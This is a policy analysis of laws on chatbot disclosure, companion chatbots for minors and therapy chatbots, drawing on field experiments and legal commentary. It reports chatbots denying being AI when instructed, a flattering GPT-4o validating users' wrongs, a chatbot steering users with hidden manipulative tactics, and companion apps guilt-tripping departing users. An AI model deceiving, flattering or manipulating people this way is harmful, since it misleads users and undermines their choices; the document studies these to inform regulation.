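In the European Union, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It makes the provider, the company that develops the chatbot, responsible for disclosure, rather than a shop that uses it. People must learn that they are dealing with an AI system by the first interaction at the latest, according to the law firm Covington. Another firm, William Fry, says the exception for obvious cases is narrow. Companies had little time to study the official guidance, because the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) came out on July 20,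 and it left formal adoption until every translation was ready.

| Law | Who must disclose | When the duty applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, 2019 | Anyone using a bot online to sell or to influence a vote | If they intend to deceive |
| Maine | Anyone using a bot in trade with consumers | If consumers may take it for a human |
| New Jersey | Anyone using a bot to sell or advertise goods or real estate | At the start of the conversation |
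| Utah, sellers | Sellers using generative AI with consumers | If the consumer asks, unless the seller has already disclosed it |
| Utah, professionals | State-regulated professionals using generative AI | At the start of high-risk conversations |
| EU, Article 50(1) | Developers of interactive AI systems | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
| California, AB 1609 | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | If a reasonable customer would probably take the chatbot for a human |

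Companies in other American states may also have to disclose their chatbots. DLA Piper points out that federal law on deceptive business practices can require disclosure when customers don't expect a chatbot and its presence would affect what they do.

### Announcing the machine and not lying about it

A rule against claiming to be human works as a narrow ban, because it stops a company from lying but doesn't require it to disclose anything unprompted. Washington State's House Bill 2225, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, combines such a ban with a duty to disclose. Operators of companion chatbots must disclose that the chatbot is artificial at the start and repeat the notice during long conversations. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

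Suppose a chatbot called Marcus sells shoes without any notice that it is a machine, and no customer asks. The company has broken a duty to announce but hasn't lied. Now suppose a small banner reads "AI assistant", but the chatbot tells a doubtful customer that it is a real person. The company has met its duty to announce, so the lie violates only the prohibition on claiming to be human.

In sales, prohibiting chatbots from claiming to be human places almost no burden on an honest company, because nobody has a legitimate use for that lie. But it protects fewer people than requiring disclosure does. Gausen and colleagues showed 784 people from 49 countries the last message of a conversation and asked what they would write or say to find out whether they were dealing with an AI system. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions about this. Others were questions about the speaker's life ("Are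 you married?") or proposals for a video call, and many made no attempt to find out. Customers who never suspect they are talking to a chatbot won't ask either, so a prohibition alone leaves them believing it is a person.

Washington's law mostly leaves out ordinary service chatbots. The House version, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), exempts a customer-service bot unless it sustains a relationship with the user and produces output likely to stir emotions. According to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, the law has trouble separating exempt bots from covered ones. California's AB 1609 covers service chatbots directly. It bars large companies from presenting one as human and requires them to disclose that it is a chatbot where customers would otherwise be likely to be misled.

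Whether a chatbot complies with such rules depends partly on its operator's instructions. Gausen and colleagues gave 17 text models roles such as bank service agent, with no instruction about disclosure, and asked them directly whether they were human. Depending on the model, between 8% and 92% of answers plainly disclosed that it was an AI. In a further test of the models with the highest rates, adding a single instruction never to admit being AI cut disclosure to between 3% and 27%.

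These failures include evasive answers as well as outright lies, and a ban on claiming to be human might not cover all the evasions. Article 50(1) also has a weakness here, because it puts the duty on the developer, while a shop that uses the system can often stop the model from answering truthfully with a one-sentence instruction. A fixed notice in the chat window is harder to override, which is a good reason to require one instead of relying on the model's answers.

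### What the notice costs a seller

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of how disclosure affects chatbot sales, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When the chatbots didn't disclose that they were machines, they sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

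The same technology was selling the same product, so the notice caused the fall in sales. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though it had performed as well as skilled staff. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, but a customer who is told after the sales pitch has listened to it believing the caller was human. The EU's rule on timing does not allow that delay.

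Another field experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot cut response rates by about 11%. The work dates from 2022 or earlier, though it appeared in print in 2026. Part of the difference may be that a driver who answers a call about a load commits to less than a customer who takes out a loan.

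Luo and colleagues also found a smaller penalty among customers with prior experience of AI. Far more people have such experience now, so the penalty should have shrunk, and a large trial suggests that it has. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested a sales chatbot called Javo on 100 websites from May to September. Every conversation included the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On the 20 sites that also had staffed live chat, 11.26% of visitors who engaged with the chatbot bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with human staff.

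The trial never tested the chatbot without the notice, so it can't directly measure how much the notice reduces sales. But if the notice still cut sales by 80%, the same chatbot without it would have had to persuade about 56% of the people it talked to, five times the human rate. That is hard to believe, so the reduction among people who start a conversation must now be far smaller, at least for online shopping and travel.

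That comparison excludes visitors who saw the notice and never typed a message. Counting everyone, including people who never opened the chat, revenue per visitor across the sites that sell directly was 10.0% higher with the chatbot than without one. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo and has an interest in the result. Even so, the trial suggests that a sales chatbot can now disclose that it is a machine and still be profitable.

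Disclosing AI use can still reduce trust in other settings. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted those who disclosed their AI use less than those who didn't. This held for individuals such as professors and for organizations such as investment funds, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

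In August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to state publicly how their projects used AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared 35,832 projects from the year before and the year after. After the rule took effect, projects involving AI raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers, relative to other projects.

The 39.8% figure is an unreliable estimate of disclosure's effect. Wang and Liang identified AI projects by keywords, which flagged about 5,300 over the two years, but only 1,220 projects made a disclosure, so many flagged projects probably carried no notice even after the rule. Backers may also have become less willing to fund AI projects that year for other reasons, for instance because more of the projects were bad.

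The results on wording are more useful. Disclosures did better when they explained specifically what the AI had done and sounded personal and honest. They did worse when they gushed about the technology. Projects with a vague, impersonal disclosure raised an estimated 82% less money than comparable projects without a disclosure, while projects with a specific, personal one raised an estimated 20% less. Creators who write careful disclosures probably run better campaigns in general, so wording may not explain all of the difference.

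Wang and Liang ran small online experiments in which they changed only the wording of the disclosure. On a seven-point scale, people's willingness to pledge money averaged 4.8 after a specific disclosure and 3.2 after a vague one. It averaged 3.2 after an overenthusiastic disclosure and 4.6 after a calmer one. Only about 40 people read each version, and they pledged no real money, but the differences are large. This suggests that a service chatbot would put off fewer customers with a notice explaining what it can do and how to reach a person than with a bare "AI" label.

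### Why honest companies need enforcement

If disclosure costs sales, an honest company loses customers to a competitor that keeps quiet. Suppose disclosure would cost a company L a year, and the chance that someone catches it hiding a chatbot is p. Exposure would cost it a fine of F and a loss of trust worth R. Hiding pays whenever

L > p(F + R)

Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed for using AI reduces trust more than admitting it voluntarily. This helps honest companies, but only if hidden chatbots are likely enough to be caught, and they are hard to detect. An investigator who opens a chat window usually can't tell from the text whether a person is typing, and asking directly fails if the operator has told the model to deny being AI. Reliable proof may require staffing records, software contracts or information from an employee.

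The fines in AB 1609, at most $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, look low for the companies it covers. For a business with $500 million in annual revenue, a notice that reduced revenue by 0.1% would cost $500,000 a year, a hundred times the maximum first fine. How well the fines deter companies depends on whether courts treat each misled customer as a separate violation, which the law doesn't specify. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, so a misled customer has to persuade one to act.

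Washington lets consumers sue. A court can award actual damages and may triple the award up to $25,000, according to K&L Gates' *Washington State Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law* (2026). This lets many more people enforce the law, but a customer who got the right shoes from an undisclosed chatbot would have trouble showing any damages. Maine's approach fits this kind of harm better because it punishes the practice without proof of injury.

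The EU threatens much larger fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but its enforcement is weak in staffing and organization. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that national authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office and the EU's data protection supervisor. Gao (2026) reported on the Chinese business news site Yicai that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact point for enforcement. The size of the fine does little to deter a company in a country without a working regulator.

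### Customers who leave a chatbot that would have served them

Service chatbots are a poor case for an outright ban. If the notice removes nearly all the harm from deception, a disclosure rule leaves a total of about (1 − s)Bb, where s is the share of use the notice deters. A ban leaves at most (1 − c)Bb, where c is the share of use the ban stops. The ban can do better only if c is smaller than s, and a ban that weak would have little point.

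When disclosure puts customers off using a chatbot, the benefits they lose still matter. In *Artificial intelligence can improve sales by four times compared to some human* (2019), Luo argued that chatbots save customers trouble and can lower prices by reducing labor costs. Field experiments in online retail give some support. In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), Fang and colleagues found that AI tools raised sales by up to 16.3% without increasing returns or lowering customer ratings. The gains were larger among less experienced shoppers. If those shoppers are also the ones a notice puts off, disclosure deprives them of useful help.

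However, the lost sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment didn't necessarily harm customers. The product was a loan renewal, and some people who hung up may have been better off without it. The 80% fall in sales shows how much business the lender lost by disclosing, but nobody knows how many of those lost sales also left customers worse off.

The usual reply is that customers are entitled to choose, even if they choose badly. Some want a person who can bend a rule or take responsibility for a promise, and some object to companies replacing staff with chatbots. In one company's survey of 594 consumers, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a live person than deal with an AI assistant immediately, and 57% said companies adopt such assistants mainly to save money or eliminate jobs. These customers may underestimate a competent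 chatbot, but a seller has no right to get around their preference by deceiving them.

The case for disclosure is convincing when the customer has somewhere else to go. Someone who learns that a bank's only support channel is a chatbot still can't reach a person. AB 1609 addresses this by requiring companies to make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a human within 15 minutes of a request, or to give them an appointment within one business day. InternetWorks, an industry group, objected that the bill treated free apps, paid subscriptions and online marketplaces alike. The enacted law exempts services with a free option, which answers part of that objection. The remaining cost falls on large companies that would prefer not to employ human support staff, and their customers can respond to the notice by asking for a person.

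## Reminders or banned features for companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are those that companies build, or people use, for an ongoing personal relationship, such as a friendship or romantic partnership. Since November 2025, a New York law has required them to remind users at least once every three hours that no human is replying. The reminder must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (2026).

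A notice can correct a shopper who mistakes a sales chatbot for a person, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening nearly always knows that it is software. Parents and legislators worry about problems that arise despite that knowledge: emotional dependence, flattery, sexual content and, according to several lawsuits, suicide and self-harm among teenagers. A reminder addresses none of these directly, and within a year New York had added a ban.

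### From notices to bans

California passed its own companion law, Senate Bill 243, in October 2025. The law requires recurring reminders only for users the company knows to be minors, and the reminders must also tell them to take a break. That month Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have banned companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause certain harms. He objected that such broad restrictions might keep minors from using these products at all.

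By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, and three of them (New York's, California's and Hawaii's) were in force. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to help. Washington's law also forbids chatbots from claiming to be human. Ten add duties toward minors, mostly to take "reasonable measures" against things like sexual content and emotional manipulation.

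Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, resembles the bill that Newsom vetoed. It forbids companies to offer minors a companion if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" any of a list of harmful interactions. A company that tried hard to prevent those interactions and failed would comply with a "reasonable measures" rule but might still violate Connecticut's. A determined user can get a language model to produce almost anything, so a cautious company may turn minors away.

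New York's second law, Senate Bill 9051B, bans particular features. The state Assembly passed it unanimously in June 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported, and the governor signed it on October 28. From January 1, 2027, companies may not offer minors any of the twelve kinds of feature in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026):

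| Aim | Banned features |
| --- | --- |
| Stop the chatbot from posing as a person | Suggesting that it is human, alive or has feelings; implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them; giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals; deceiving minors about its being a machine |
| Limit emotional pull | Flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions about the user's feelings; putting engagement ahead of safety; using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
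| Block dangerous content | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; sexually explicit material |
| Cover future designs | Any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation |

The law covers almost any AI system that holds a conversation, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts customer-service chatbots and some other tools if they can't discuss unrelated topics. A general assistant can still help a teenager with chemistry after dropping the banned features. But removing the simulated relationship from a companion app would make it a different product, so the law effectively bans these apps from serving minors.

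California instead requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit, under a law signed in September 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The law relies on developers changing their behavior in response to disclosure, since the facts go to an auditor who can understand them.

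### Whether reminders help or harm

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo think that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could make matters worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument, which they published in a journal in February 2026. The two researchers start from several studies in which people became strongly attached to their chatbot companions even though they knew the companions weren't human.

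Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human might strengthen their attachment to it. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or spread gossip at school, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. The reminder could therefore encourage the kind of conversation that creates dependence.

The two researchers also expect reminders to hurt some people. Users who get real comfort from a companion can feel sad that it isn't a person, and being reminded may make a lonely user feel lonelier. The researchers fear that in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

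This is an opinion paper, and neither researcher has run a trial of reminders. Several studies support the claim that users already know the chatbot isn't human. The claim that reminders deepen attachment combines two findings from other settings, and it is far from obvious that people will confide more after repeated reminders of something they already knew. The warning about suicide draws on individual cases, which can't show that a reminder would cause harm, but it is still a good reason to test reminders before sending them to millions of people, some of them in crisis.

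There is also a reasonable case for reminders. Users who know that a chatbot isn't human can lose sight of that during a long, intimate conversation. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) called for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, instead of a single disclosure, and for a route to human help when a user shows signs of despair or psychosis. A user who has begun to believe that a chatbot is conscious and in love with them may need more than one reminder. California's version may also do some good simply by interrupting the conversation, whatever the wording. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts if companies choose the wording and timing carefully.

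A three-hour timer triggers reminders regardless of what is happening in the conversation. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young users of the companion platform Character.AI, mentions reports of teenagers spending up to seven hours a day there. Someone who did that in one sitting would get two timed reminders, and either could arrive during a harmless role-play or a confession. New York's wording is also easier to challenge in court than a plain "you are talking to an AI", because people disagree about whether AI systems could have feelings.

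The bigger weakness is that the reminder gives companies nothing to improve. The trans fat label worked because the number differed between products and a food maker could lower it, but "This is not a human" is equally true of the most careful companion and the most manipulative one. A law could instead require companies to publish something that varies, such as how often the chatbot pressures users who try to leave. A high figure would embarrass the company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which answered goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss out. These tactics kept people chatting for longer.

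### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

The best test of labels so far concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 adults each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The conflicts were over things like excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. The chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

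All participants talked to the same flattering chatbot, but the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth read the same warning plus a statement that such validation harms people's relationships and well-being. The banner stayed on screen throughout. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and how far they had been in the right, and said whether they should apologize, make things better or change something about themselves.

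The results below are effect sizes (d), the difference from the group without a banner, measured in standard deviations. A d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Feeling in the right | Wish to repair the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "AI, not human" | No detectable change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Sycophancy warning with its harms | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

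The plain AI notice, which is roughly what all twelve states require, had no detectable effect on anything the team measured. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. Neither warning reliably changed how right people felt or how much they wanted to repair the conflict. People who had read that the chatbot would agree with them even when they were wrong were about as sure of themselves as people who had read nothing.

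In laboratory experiments, advisers' inflated numbers similarly influenced listeners who knew about the conflict of interest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects how people judge the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. None of the labels weakened that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but doubt that it is flattering them.

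The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit from explicit warnings. Before collecting data, the team set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and for both explicit warnings, the margin of error on how much participants felt they were in the right includes a reduction of about 0.2. The experiment also had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, so it can't show what share of the flattery's effect a label would have to cancel.

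A label would probably affect companion users even less than it affected these participants, who were adults speaking briefly with a chatbot they had no history with. A sixteen-year-old who has confided in the same character for six months has more reason to ignore a banner, and will have seen it hundreds of times. The explicit warnings did slightly reduce participants' wish to return (d = −0.15 and −0.11), which is useful for a product that people overuse. A plain AI notice probably does almost nothing to reduce harm from companion chatbots, while an explicit warning may do a little better, mostly by making the product less attractive.

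### Warnings during the conversation

A more intrusive kind of disclosure did much better in an October 2026 study. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave 488 American adults a chatbot that pursued a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM, which exposed the chatbot's tactics during the conversation, and the rest used an ordinary chat window.

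DISARM first appeared at the chatbot's third reply, when a notice in the middle of the screen warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and identified the pressure in its latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag appeared under each manipulative reply. Users could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing them and what hidden aim it might serve.

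Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. Participants with DISARM were also less inclined to act on the advice (d = −0.52), a medium-sized effect several times larger than that of any banner.

Specific, timely disclosure probably works where a general label fails, but neither experiment tested this. Smith and colleagues compared DISARM with no disclosure, so a plain banner reading "this chatbot may manipulate you" might have achieved part of the effect. The experiments also differed in what the chatbots did, since one had a hidden agenda and the other flattered users. A hidden agenda becomes much less effective once somebody points it out, because the user then has a reason to resist. Flattery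 is pleasant to believe, and a user who has just been told "you were right to leave" may not want to resist it.

One result suggests that timing matters. At the end, the researchers told everybody about the chatbot's hidden aim. People who had used DISARM still rated the advice lower, and were less inclined to follow it, than people who learned of the aim only then. A warning that comes after the advice has influenced people seems to undo only part of that influence, though DISARM users had also received far more detail.

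The largest obstacle to requiring something like DISARM is that the interface had access to the chatbot's plan, in which the chatbot chose each tactic before writing. When the team tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, two researchers agreed only moderately about 100 replies, and an AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance. A real interface without access to the plan would miss manipulative replies and flag innocent ones.

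A company that could reliably detect manipulation by its own chatbot could simply block the reply instead of labeling it. It would make little sense for a law to let a companion guilt-trip a teenager as long as a label explained the tactic. In-conversation warnings fit better where a tactic is sometimes legitimate, or where an independent tool monitors a chatbot whose maker won't fix it. They could start with goodbyes, which software can recognize far more easily than manipulation in general. A warning that appears when a companion pleads with a departing user seems feasible now.

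### What happened when Character.AI shut teenagers out

Character.AI lets users talk to millions of characters that other users have created. On October 29, 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that until then the company limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company also promised a new system for checking ages.

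This was a company's own decision, but it is the closest thing yet to a trial of a ban on companions for minors. To learn much from it, we would need to know how many teenagers stopped, how many lied about their age, and where the others went, but nobody appears to have published those numbers. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports that users could easily sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people were still getting in. Some teenagers welcomed the change, though a few forum comments can't show how common that feeling was. One Reddit user quoted in *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* was "so mad about the ban" but also happy that the addiction might finally end.

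Social media bans give some idea of how age checks can fail. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) interviewed children who faced birth-date questions and selfie checks on platforms such as TikTok and Snapchat. Many thought the platforms enforced the ban only superficially. One child gave TikTok their real age and still kept the account.

It is also unclear whether teenagers who left Character.AI moved to smaller companion apps or to a general assistant. In August 2026 OpenAI began automatically enrolling young users in a stricter version of ChatGPT (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). By October the advocacy group Common Sense Media had tested it, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The group helped write New York's ban, so it has a position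 to defend, and its verdict doesn't establish whether ChatGPT is better or worse for teenagers than Character.AI was.

The missing numbers matter because if a ban ends a share c of the use and the rest moves to a substitute k times as harmful, (1 − c)k of the original harm remains. If half of the use moves to something equally harmful, the harm falls by half, but if the substitute is twice as harmful, the harm doesn't fall at all. A state ban should have a higher c than one company's policy because it also covers the company's rivals.

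Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it will close the platform if it can't find a suitable buyer. The bankruptcy can't be attributed to the exclusion of minors alone, because the company also faced lawsuits and was still burning through a lot of cash, according to the bankruptcy documents described in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

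### What the bans cost

A ban for minors also affects adults, because a company has to find out who is a minor. New York's law treats every user as a minor until the company has checked, and clicking "I am over 18" doesn't count as a check. An adult who refuses the check gets the restricted version. But the law requires companies to offer at least one method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the data after the check.

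Some people will leave a platform rather than comply. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, describes a user who feared hacking or identification and quit a platform that asked for a face scan. Companion users have more to fear than most because their chat logs may contain things they have told nobody else. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans and would rely on transparency, parental controls and narrower safeguards. But the overreliance study also shows that users can't always protect themselves. One user told a chatbot during a role-play that they were underage, and it continued with sexual language, which no disclosure to the user would have prevented.

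Vague wording is a more serious problem, and New York could have avoided some of it. The law doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy". Whether telling a student that an essay is excellent counts as flattery or useful feedback depends on how good the essay is, so an enforcer has to judge the essay as well as the chatbot. Under the ban on personal opinions, a tutoring chatbot that writes "I think your second draft is stronger" may break the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Because penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, companies will probably make their chatbots blander than the law requires, or block minors.

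The memory rule could work against safety. It bars a chatbot from using what a minor revealed about their mental health in an earlier session. Read literally, that would stop a chatbot from taking into account suicidal thoughts that a teenager mentioned the day before. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, by contrast, require companies to escalate their response to users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, according to Tobey and colleagues. New York's rule would also stop a tutoring chatbot from using an earlier disclosure that a student has dyslexia. The state's attorney general can issue regulations and should probably settle the safety problem early.

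The bans on flattery and opinions are also the most likely to fail in court, because they depend on what the chatbot says, and the Supreme Court's ruling on Colorado's counseling law shows how strictly judges may treat such rules. Bans on sexual material for minors, or on urging a child to keep secrets from adults, are clearer and sacrifice almost no benefit. But the evidence for going beyond labels is strongest for flattery, since explicit warnings barely reduced its influence. A narrower rule could define sycophancy by a test, such as how often a chatbot endorses conduct that most people would call wrong, and set a limit that companies could check before release.

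Finally, a ban can take comfort away from users who rely on a companion to cope. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, some of these users supported sensible limits for minors but described a sudden, total cut-off as harmful. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarizes a study by Laestadius and colleagues of emotional dependence on the companion app Replika, whose users reported intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. It also describes a group of "satisfied dependents", who are less lonely than other users but score higher on problematic use. For them, the benefit and the harm come from the same feature, so a ban can't remove the harm without also removing the benefit.

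The average benefit may be smaller than such accounts suggest. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for three weeks. Among the 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. However, using an assigned chatbot for three weeks is very different from using a companion one has sought out, and the average effect could be zero even if some people benefited and others were harmed.

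How a ban is introduced may matter nearly as much as what it forbids. Character.AI gradually tightened limits on its teenage users for about four weeks before its ban. New York's law takes effect nine weeks after the governor signed it, and doesn't require companies to warn young users that a companion is about to change or to point them to anyone else they could talk to.

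## Therapy chatbots in Utah, Illinois and Nevada

Therapy chatbots respond roughly as a therapist would when a user describes panic attacks or a low mood. In 2025, Utah allowed them under a disclosure rule from May, while Nevada banned them from July and Illinois from August. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists five more states that have since chosen bans (Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont), though the seven laws are rather different. Tennessee's bars chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, according to *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026), a much narrower restriction than Illinois's.

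### What the three laws require

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold the kind of conversation a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. The law applies only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and not a human before anyone can use it, when a user starts a conversation after seven days without using it, and whenever a user asks.

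The notice probably does little by itself. Few people who download a therapy app think a person is typing, and the plain AI notice in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on flattery had no detectable effect. The more useful parts of Utah's law are bans. A supplier may not sell users' messages or identifiable health information, and may share health information only in a few cases, such as with a contractor that needs it to run the chatbot. The chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. But the supplier may not use what the user typed to choose or tailor the advertisement, so it can't advertise sleeping pills to a user because they mentioned insomnia.

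Utah also gives companies a reason to test their chatbots. A supplier that the state accuses of unlawful or unprofessional conduct, including practicing without a license, has a defense if it filed a written safety policy with the licensing division and was following it at the time. Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots* lists fifteen things the policy must cover. For example, licensed therapists must take part in developing the chatbot, and the supplier must have a way to respond in real time when someone is in acute physical danger. The most demanding requirement is to test the chatbot before release and regularly afterward to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human.

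No company has to file a policy, and the statute doesn't require the division to approve one. The defense doesn't apply to other claims, such as a lawsuit by a bereaved family. A company can conclude from its own tests that its chatbot is as safe as a therapist, and internal audits are enough. Even so, the defense is probably the part of Utah's law most likely to change a product, because a company loses it by breaking its own policy.

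The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Even a licensed professional may not let an AI system communicate therapeutically with a client, and the act counts reassuring someone in distress as therapeutic communication. Professionals may use AI for scheduling and record-keeping. The act is therefore a ban on therapy chatbots rather than a licensing rule, because no evidence of safety or amount of oversight would make one legal.

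Nevada's ban depends on how a company builds and describes its system. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also may not claim, or knowingly program the system to claim, that it is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor. Public schools may not use AI to do a school counselor's work on pupils' mental health. The state must also publish advice on finding licensed care, getting free or low-cost help in a crisis, and using AI when seeking help.

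| | Utah | Illinois | Nevada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | May 7, 2025 | August 1, 2025 | July 1, 2025 |
| Can a company offer a therapy chatbot? | Yes, with notices and limits on data and advertising | No | No |
| Can a licensed therapist let a chatbot treat a client? | The chatbot law does not forbid it | No | No |
| Self-help products | Outside the law if they only provide scripted exercises | Exempt if they don't claim to offer therapy | Exempt if they don't claim to offer professional care |
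| Maximum fine per violation | $2,500 | $10,000 | $15,000 |

### Where Illinois users could go instead

The Illinois ban drove out at least one specialized app within two weeks. Ash, marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, began blocking users in the state, as Rinehart (2025) reported in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*. The company first told users it had decided not to operate there while the state worked out its policy. By September it was using the app to urge people to email their legislators. It complained that the law had shut out Ash but left the chatbots legislators were actually worried about "free to cause harm," according to Newsday (2025).

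Ash's maker is right about the gap, though it has an obvious interest. Many people already discuss their mental health with ChatGPT, and anyone who lost Ash could switch to it without leaving home or paying anything. Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" clearly leaves out a general assistant. Illinois's law is less clear, because it covers services provided to "improve" someone's mental health but exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Utah's definition may reach further than either ban, since it can cover a chatbot that reasonable people believe will help them manage depression, however the company markets it.

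Another app stayed in Illinois and changed its description. Earkick described its chatbot, which looks like a cartoon panda, as "Your empathetic AI counselor" on its website until September 2025, when it changed the wording to "chatbot for self care." The company had at first avoided the word "therapist" and adopted it only after users wrote it in reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. Its chief executive told Newsday that parts of the Illinois law were still "very muddy." If a company can comply by changing a few words, the law mostly regulates marketing, and the chatbot's conversations can stay the same. Regulating marketing still has some value, since a person in serious trouble may rely more on an app described as a counselor.

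No fine or complaint under the Illinois law appears to have become public. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, doubts that a maximum fine of $10,000 will deter companies, but notes that some apps had already left (IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*). So far the law seems to have worked through the threat of a fine, which has mainly affected companies that openly call their product therapy.

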